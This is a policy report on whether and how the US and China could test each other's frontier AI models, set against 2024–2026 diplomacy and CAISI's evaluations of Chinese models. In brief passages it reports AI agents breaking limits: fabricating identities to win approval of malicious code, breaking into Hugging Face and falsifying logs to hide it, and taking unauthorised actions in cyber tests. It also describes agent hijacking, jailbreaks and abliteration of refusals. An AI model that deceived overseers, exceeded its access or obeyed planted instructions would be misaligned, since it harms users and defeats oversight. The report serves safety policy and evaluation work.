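# Safety Testing of Frontier AI Across the United States and China: Prospects and Obstacles

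## What a cross-border safety test is, and where the two governments stand

In a cross-border AI safety test, people who answer to one country examine a model whose developer works in another, to find out what harm it could do. They don't need permission if the developer has made the model available to download. More ambitious tests require an agreement. Two governments could give each other access to models that are not public, or their experts could run a joint test using the same questions and scoring.

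The United States and China are the obvious pair for cross-border testing because companies in the two countries build nearly all of the most capable models. As of early December 2026, their governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither has announced that it will let the other test anything. The closest official statement is one sentence about swapping methods, in a speech the US Treasury secretary gave in November.

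### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write software, look for security holes in it and explain a chemistry paper. Developers do not build these abilities in one by one, and they often learn what a new model can do only by trying it out, so people test models for danger. This year's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so an agreement that listed models by name would quickly go out of date.

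Training an AI model produces a very large collection of numbers called weights. They start at roughly random values, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's answers. The software that runs the weights is short by comparison, and most of the value is in the weights themselves. Anyone who has them can run the model unmonitored on their own computers and alter it with further training. Because weights are stored as files, a copy works as well as the original, and a developer that has let a copy out cannot get it back.

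An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released many such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, meaning that they don't release the weights and outsiders can use the models only through the developer's service. Outsiders usually get API (application programming interface) access, which lets them send requests to the model over the network and receive its answers.

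Testers can do much more with a model's weights than with API access. Through an API, they can put a million questions to a model and score the answers, but they cannot look inside it or switch off the developer's filters. They also have to trust that the model answering is the one the developer named. The developer can see every question, which is a problem when the questions reveal what a government fears. Having the weights removes all of these limits, but it also takes away the developer's control. An American agency can therefore test a Chinese open-weight model at any time without asking Beijing, while a Chinese agency has no such option with the strongest American models.

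### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what harm a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves unsupervised. These properties are separate, and a single "safety score" would hide the difference between a weak model with poor safeguards and a very capable model with good ones.

A test for dangerous capability checks whether a model could help someone do serious damage. A tester might put the model on an isolated computer with a program that has a known security hole, tell it to break in, and count how many of twenty attempts succeed. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, better tools or some extra training might have led to a success. Testers call making such improvements elicitation, and a low score means little unless you know how much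 of it they did. They would rather test a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to try doesn't show whether it could succeed.

A safeguard test examines how well a model's refusals hold up when a tester acts as an attacker. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, and many add separate filters that catch dangerous answers. If the model will not explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester asks again in another language, then as a scene in a novel, then in ten harmless-looking pieces, and records how many hours it takes to get something useful. The test has limited value for an open-weight model, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

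Testing how models behave unsupervised has become more pressing as developers sell them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, with little human checking. The tester gives the agent a task and some freedom, then watches what it does when the permitted method fails. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an Anthropic model in a British security test made up identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, an episode that came to light in August 2026.

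Such exercises can themselves do harm. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. If Chinese testers had been running that exercise on an American model, the technical problem would also have become a diplomatic one for the two governments.

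### The official record, May 2024 to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, described an "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views" on AI risks and governance, and repeated China's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. The two sides seem to have had different aims. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy, took as a sign that the United States wanted a professional discussion of AI safety. It thought China was mainly trying to maintain the wider relationship, much as in climate talks. Two years later, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found that the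 meeting had produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules.

President Trump and President Xi discussed the subject themselves in Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May, during the summit, Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Chinese account, given five days later, was less detailed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told a briefing that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

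That dialogue opened in New York on 20 September, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They agreed to keep talking and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that the Chinese side had its own doubts about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

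China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks had moved from the security officials and diplomats who met in Geneva to the people who negotiate tariffs. The move helps in that the trade teams meet often and both leaders follow their work, but a trade delegation is not an obvious place for engineers who could compare test methods. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had urged both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the way the Geneva meeting stalled.

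Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the only written commitments so far. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on 25 September, Washington time; Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its points. China's text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), appeared the next day. On AI the two run almost in parallel:

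| | US text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
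| Testing of models | nothing | nothing |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the two governments mean the same technology. The White House listed an agreement between the leaders to use the new term. China's eight points don't mention this agreement, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

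The key phrase in both texts is "exchange views", which does not require either side to show the other anything. The incident channel is the more concrete promise, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

Bessent first raised testing on the record on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said Washington expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the line from his prepared remarks. Bessent also expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. The phrase "best practices", which in May had meant keeping powerful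 models away from non-state actors, now covered what a developer or a government does before a model reaches the public.

In that sentence, Bessent was only voicing an expectation, to an American audience, about sharing methods. Each country would describe how it tests its own models without handing over any models, test questions or results. That would still be a sensible place to begin, because neither government can do much with the other's scores without knowing how they were produced. It is less clear what Washington would share. The September Reuters story in ThePrint said that the criteria for American pre-release reviews had not been released.

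Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words about human control at the White House in September, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows.

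Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. Afterwards, he told the television network CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that none of the written statements from the talks include this understanding, so it rests on Bessent's word. Neither government announced anything on testing.

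The two texts left room for different readings of the exchange promised for November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) read the American wording as referring to the Shenzhen summit itself. But 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, said that both governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and that their teams had already held several rounds of talks on its agenda and participants. No public confirmation has surfaced that the session took place or that testing was on the agenda, so it is too early to treat Bessent's expectation as fulfilled.

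The incident channel is in a similar state. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that Bessent's November remarks did not indicate that the channel was working. In early December, *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, in the Hanoi newspaper Hà Nội Mới, still found no announcement from either side.

### What they agreed, and what they left out

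So the two governments have firmly committed only to talk and to set up a means of warning each other. They have not taken three further steps that would matter for safety testing: testing each other's models, giving each other access to their models for that purpose, and slowing development if a test finds something alarming.

Bessent's sentence about methods is the only statement on testing. On access, Trump came close to refusing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters on 26 September, the day after the summit ended, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", a politician's estimate rather than a measurement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also places the United States ahead, but thinks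 China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, VOA reported.

Trump was talking about sharing in general, so his objection might not rule out a narrow arrangement for testers. It is still discouraging for anyone who hopes Chinese evaluators will be allowed to work on an unreleased American model. MacCarthy and Schonander support the dialogue but want access to US models kept off the agenda altogether.

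Trump also rejected slowing down, saying in the same remarks that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". His later statements are harder to reconcile. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. No text has followed to clarify what he meant. In his CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

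McGuire suspects September's results may be close to the most the relationship will allow, though he thinks dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Others are asking for more. At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for a hotline between the West and China, Hà Nội Mới reported. She also proposed that the two sides coordinate their AI safety assessments and that developers allow independent testing before release.

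## Deciding whether to test together, and for which risks

Coordinating AI safety assessments, as Metreweli proposed in Doha, could mean anything from two agencies running similar tests in their own countries to foreign inspectors working in a developer's office. A good argument against the inspectors may not apply to the similar tests, so it helps to distinguish the arrangements before weighing the objections.

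### Five forms of cooperation

The least intrusive form of cooperation is parallel testing. Each country tests the models within its reach for roughly the same dangers, and at most tells the other that it is doing so. Each gets safer models at home and, if the other side tests seriously, a lower chance that a foreign model causes trouble on its territory. Each discloses only what it chooses to publish, but neither government finds out whether the other's tests are any good.

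In a method exchange, the two sides explain how they test: which dangers they look for, what tools they give the model, how they score it and what result would make them act. Bessent's sentence about best practices describes this form. Each side can fix gaps in its own testing and better understand the other's published scores. But each side also reveals something about what it fears and how skilled its testers are, and it may teach the other a technique for getting a model to perform better.

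Joint testing of an open model goes a step further. Both countries download the same weights, run the same questions on their own computers and compare scores. Nobody has to hand over a model, and any difference in the scores must come from the testing because the model is identical. The two sides have to share the questions and some of what they know about eliciting a model's capabilities. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing might reasonably ask why only Chinese companies' products are being tested. Including an American open-weight model would help address that concern.

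With reciprocal access, each side examines the other's unreleased models, so a government would learn what a foreign model can do before its public release. Between rivals, this would require both sides to reveal sensitive information. The developer would show a competitor's government what it plans to release and supply answers that could help train a competing model. The testers would reveal their most sensitive questions to a foreign company.

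A standing inspectorate would have permanent staff with the right to enter laboratories and data centres and test what they found there. It is the only one of the five that might catch a developer hiding a model, but it would also reveal the most, because inspectors would see hardware, security systems and research in progress. Neither country imposes anything like it at home. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory, with continuing access to training. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao pointed out that US regulation does not require this and that Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a role. Neither government is likely to admit the other's evaluators before it has placed its own inside laboratories.

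*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes "coordination", in which parties pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from "collaboration", in which they pursue them jointly. In this range, parallel testing is coordination, a method exchange can be close to it, and anything beyond that is collaboration. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. But they are allies, and most of the objections below are about what changes when the partner is a rival.

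### What a promise is worth

American critics doubt that a Chinese commitment on AI safety would mean much, and some history supports them. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and now a fellow at the research group GovAI, reviewed that history in September 2026 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived and, in Kimmel's view, unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

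Communication channels between the two governments have failed, as have promises. When a Chinese spy balloon caused a crisis in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such moments, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A year earlier, China had suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A testing programme that depended on regular access to the other side's models could easily stop in the same way. Parallel testing would continue because it does not require that access.

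Some Chinese scholars accept the basic complaint. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance, "however sincere it may be". Dong thinks the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating has the order wrong. Cold War arms control relied on monitoring because the parties did not trust each other, and Dong wants American and Chinese scientists to develop ways of checking AI safety claims on the same principle. Dong admits that the tools are at an early stage and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. This is a good argument for starting the research, but it doesn't yet provide a way to check a Chinese promise today.

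Exchanging test methods requires much less checking. If Chinese engineers describe a test for deception, American engineers can try it on their own model and see whether it finds anything. China could withhold its best tests, and the Americans might never know, but they would be no worse off than before. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, would start the dialogue with this kind of exchange, covering risks and ways of assessing them, and would not expect any agreement at this stage.

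### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The AI dialogue opened in New York less than two weeks later. The agencies said the companies used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the agencies accused the Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission and against the American companies' terms of use.

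The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They said DeepSeek had used American models to help train its V3 and R1 models, and that its reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of the data obtained this way. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies also said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. The firms allegedly got round regional restrictions by buying access through a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on and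 hide their origin.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already sent agency heads a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory named companies and models and concluded that the Chinese government probably knew. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reported that the Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry.

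The accusations make joint testing harder to defend in Washington. An official who proposes giving Chinese testers an account on an American model will have to explain why the testers would not use it for distillation. In their advisory, the agencies also told developers to watch for accounts that run around the clock without human pauses and quickly reach their usage limits, but an automated safety evaluation can behave the same way. They suggested varying the answers given to suspected distillers, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. Chinese testers who used an American model without a special arrangement could therefore unknowingly score the wrong model.

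However, the advisory is a weaker argument against all cooperation than it first appears. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies already get as many answers as they want from released American models, so a supervised account for a few thousand test questions would add little. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, or one whose safeguards the developer has switched off for the test, because Chinese companies can't buy those answers through a transfer station. Parallel testing and method exchange don't require anyone to give a Chinese company any new model outputs.

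### Containment, and the leader's incentive

Beijing has its own reason for distrust. Dong complains that the standards for which models count as dangerous come mostly from American institutions judging American products. When Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to selected institutions first, and Dong thinks the selection followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. In Dong's view, terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy, because they protect some firms and make export controls respectable.

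Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, published in September, shows why the suspicion is hard to dispel. He argued that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Even if Beijing's view of Amodei is wrong, a Chinese official could understandably read the offer of cooperation as part of a plan to keep the United States ahead.

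The objection has most force against agreements that would limit what China builds. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. Kimmel draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. A safety test alone doesn't lock either country into second place, and some in China share the worries behind it. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260), names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is guidance rather than law, Zhao notes, but Chinese experts wrote it for Chinese developers.

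The Americans have a different problem, because the country in front may see nothing to gain from testing together. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" and still an adviser to Trump, put the US lead at six to nine months, about half of what Trump claimed in September. "So really, every month counts," Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against heavy regulation, but the same reasoning applies to testing. If the lead is that short, giving China even a little technical help looks harmful to the US. Sacks also thinks the danger is overstated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Anyone who agrees with him on both counts will think joint testing gives up a lot for very little protection.

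However, he has not ruled out talking to China. In May, Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reported that he thought the two countries might find some shared interests despite their rivalry.

The best reply to the leader's objection is that one country's AI accidents can harm the other. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one common reason rivals cooperate is that they face risks no single country can manage. American companies already use Chinese models, so a dangerous flaw in one of those models is also an American problem. The risk to China from American models is just as worrying. Dong reports that in August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm, but an agent that did escape might not stay in the country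 that built it.

A country that leads in a technology can also gain by sharing safety measures with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accident there would have threatened Americans too. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. How safely an AI test can be explained depends on the test.

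### Acting without a bargain

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", an approach meant to withstand most of these objections. Each country reduces the risks of its own models to protect its own security, whatever the other does. The two stay in contact so that both get better at this and each can see roughly what the other is doing. In this report's terms, this is parallel testing with some method exchange.

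Sheehan writes that the Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a risk very seriously, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has really thought about the problem. He therefore doesn't ask either side to trust the other's intentions. Such conversations don't guarantee action, but they give analysts evidence to work with. Without them, each government will assume that the other has dropped safety to win the race. He also wants chips kept out of the talks. If China offers safety work only in exchange for looser export controls, he says, Washington should walk away, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed.

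Sheehan's rule of thumb for deciding what to share is that you would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can reliably measure either one. Still, the rule rightly compares how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If engineers judge the details too risky to discuss, Sheehan would limit the discussion to broad approaches.

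Sheehan expects both countries to benefit. The United States has the deeper tradition of research on frontier safety, while China has four years of experience making companies register and test their models. He accepts that the approach may prove insufficient. "Safety in parallel" does not oblige a country that finds something alarming in its own model to tell the other.

### What is safe to share with a rival

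Sheehan's rule leaves open which kinds of work pass it. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of researchers from Oxford, the RAND Corporation, Carnegie and other institutions, tried to sort them. They asked of each area whether cooperation would:

- push forward what AI can do everywhere, including its harmful abilities;
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead;
- expose other secrets that matter to national security;
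- give a partner with bad intentions a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a back door in shared software.

Safety work can fail the first two criteria by accident. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it behave better but also makes it more useful. The researchers then applied the criteria to four areas where governments or experts were already cooperating or had called for cooperation.

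| Area | Main danger of working on it with a rival | A way to limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: ways of checking claims about a model or its hardware | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems; a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Check only claims both sides already know about; develop the tools in public |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | A government bends the standards to favour its own companies | Write down established knowledge and avoid security topics |
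| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems, or tampers with it | Share general software for running tests |
| Evaluations: the tests themselves | A partner learns how to get more out of its models, or learns security secrets | Keep to less sensitive abilities; keep test data private |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" (April 2025) rates verification research and protocols as easier areas for cooperation, and infrastructure and evaluations as harder ones. It does not conclude that rivals should avoid the harder areas. These ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, but they explain a good deal about why governments prefer to talk about "best practices".

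Elicitation causes much of the trouble with evaluations, because a developer can use the testers' techniques in a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. Developers later built this instruction into some of their reasoning models. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also serve as a target, because it lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress towards it.

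The risk also depends on how the partners work together. The researchers think that jointly writing a set of test questions carries limited risk. A joint testing exercise is riskier because each side may need privileged access to the other's systems and models.

Bessent's proposal falls mostly on the safer side of this division, because a description of how a country tests its models is a protocol. But a protocol general enough for both governments to release may be too vague to explain why one laboratory scored a model as dangerous and another did not.

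### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests

How much a rival would gain also depends on which risk is being tested. A detailed biological test contains questions about the steps where an amateur would get stuck, along with an expert's answers for scoring. A state with its own virologists would probably learn little from them. The greater worry is a leak to someone without that expertise, which both governments have the same reason to fear. They could keep the questions and answers to themselves and share an outline of the test, including which stages of weapon-making it covers, how testers grade a model's help and what score should cause alarm.

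Cyber tests are the hardest to share. Testers build tools and instructions that make a model hack better in order to find the upper limit of its ability, and anyone who receives these can use them against real targets. Bucknall and colleagues add that estimating the threat to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival. Exercises on software with publicly known flaws give away much less, but they don't measure as much of a model's hacking ability.

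The third group of tests checks whether a model deceives its testers, evades shutdown or escapes from the computer it is supposed to stay on, which are signs that people could lose control of it. These tests help a rival least, because neither government wants a model that does such things and a test that detects them would be of little use against the other country. Sheehan includes a model's ability to evade its human operator among the dangers that the two countries should learn to test for together. Bucknall and colleagues similarly write that cooperation on the monitoring systems around a model does not seem to carry the same risks as direct evaluation of models.

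There are two drawbacks. A model that stays under control is more useful, including to a military, so testing together unavoidably gives the rival some help. If the test scenarios circulate widely, they may also end up in training data, where a model could learn to recognise them, so the two sides would have to share the scenarios with very few people.

If the only consideration is what a rival would gain, loss-of-control tests should come first, followed by biological tests in outline only. All but the simplest cyber tests should wait.

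### What negotiators think is possible

People who have taken part in talks with Chinese officials might choose a different order. Kimmel polled 13 people for the ChinaTalk article. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks, unofficial meetings between experts. Each person rated 12 possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that talks would lead to meaningful progress) and once for value in reducing serious risks.

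The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less optimistic that it would happen. They gave it a better than even chance on only two topics. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had reached an understanding in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic.

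When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the help that AI models could give to people making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Neither the officials' two topics nor these four include testing itself. It could still be part of the work on weapons, since the two governments can hardly discuss how much a model helps a bomb-maker without some way of measuring it. Kimmel proposes a working group that starts with easy information sharing and moves on to technical cooperation.

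The sample of thirteen people was small and unrepresentative, since it came from one person's professional contacts and their referrals, and all the officials were American. The result is still a useful correction to a ranking of risks based only on technical risk. Loss-of-control tests may be the safest to share, but weapons and non-state actors are easier to put on a diplomatic agenda because both governments already treat them as threats. The officials' interest in open-source software also suggests a less risky way to cooperate on cyber security, because repairing a flaw protects users in both countries, while a hacking test mainly helps whoever holds it.

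### A Chinese-led menu for joint evaluation

In November, the World Internet Conference's committee on AI issued *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which lists possible joint work in more detail. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from the two Beijing institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's own staff. Contributors included several European experts, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu, as well as Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which were both involved in the distillation dispute. No American AI developer is listed as a contributor. The writers say the text represents no country's position, and they leave out military AI.

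They would begin with methods and joint evaluations, and only later explore whether countries could accept each other's results. Their suggestions for the early work include:

- common ways of classifying risks, setting test conditions and presenting results;
- test tasks for high-impact risks, with agreed levels of severity;
- jointly written benchmarks and datasets;
- joint red teaming (organised attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) under controlled conditions;
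- tests of whole systems, including a model's tools and surroundings, repeated as versions change.

*Safety Testing of Frontier AI Across the United States and China* recommends that every evaluation separate a model's inherent harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards. This would be useful even if the two countries never ran a test together. Without that distinction, an American score for a model with its filters off and a Chinese score for the same model with its filters on could look like a disagreement about the model.

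Most of the proposed activities fit method exchange or joint testing of an open model. The proposal does not specify whose models the joint red teams would attack, so it leaves open whether access would be reciprocal. It also recommends joint risk evaluations of critical infrastructure, including systems that cross borders. These could make sense for neighbours that share a power grid, but the United States and China would each have to show a rival where its grid is weak, the kind of disclosure that Bucknall and colleagues expect many governments to refuse.

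## Testing the other country's published models without an agreement

Parallel testing, the least intrusive of these arrangements, is already happening. A Chinese laboratory published tests of American models in July 2025, and US government testers have published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Neither needed an agreement, because developers had already released the models. A tester can download a model's weights or pay to use the developer's service, and the choice affects what the tester can learn.

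### Downloading a model or renting it

The US Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so the company never saw the test questions.

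Evaluators need to set up another developer's model carefully, because installation errors can make it look worse than it is. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and a compressed version of the weights, apparently the same one that Z.ai runs for its customers. It then repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, to check that it got the same scores. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt from Z.ai telling the model how to format its answers.

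A downloaded model comes without its developer's separate filters. A tester could also remove the model's trained refusals, for instance by "abliteration", which edits them out of the weights. CAISI did not remove refusals from any model it tested. It describes its results on GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound, since they show only how easily someone could misuse the model by asking.

Models accessed through an API normally have their filters on. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Anthropic and OpenAI models with the filters switched off, but a foreign tester with an ordinary account cannot access those versions.

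*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small audit, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 both through Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and by using the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was also on in one set-up and off in the other, so either the filter or the reasoning could explain a difference in results.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

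NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published the results of the first American evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

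The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking test, the tester hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and checks whether the agent obeys them. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

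Four more evaluations followed. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026), and then GLM-5.2. It next tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Published | Chinese model | Result against American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Solved 40 percent of tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark; GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent |
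| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall, similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older; in hacking, similar to Opus 4.6, about four months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best American models reached step 28.5 |

CAISI bases its "months older" comparisons on a statistical method developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fits these numbers to all its results at once, then looks for an older American model with a similar ability. On its published scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5.5 had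 an even chance of solving a task, V4 would solve it about one time in fifteen.

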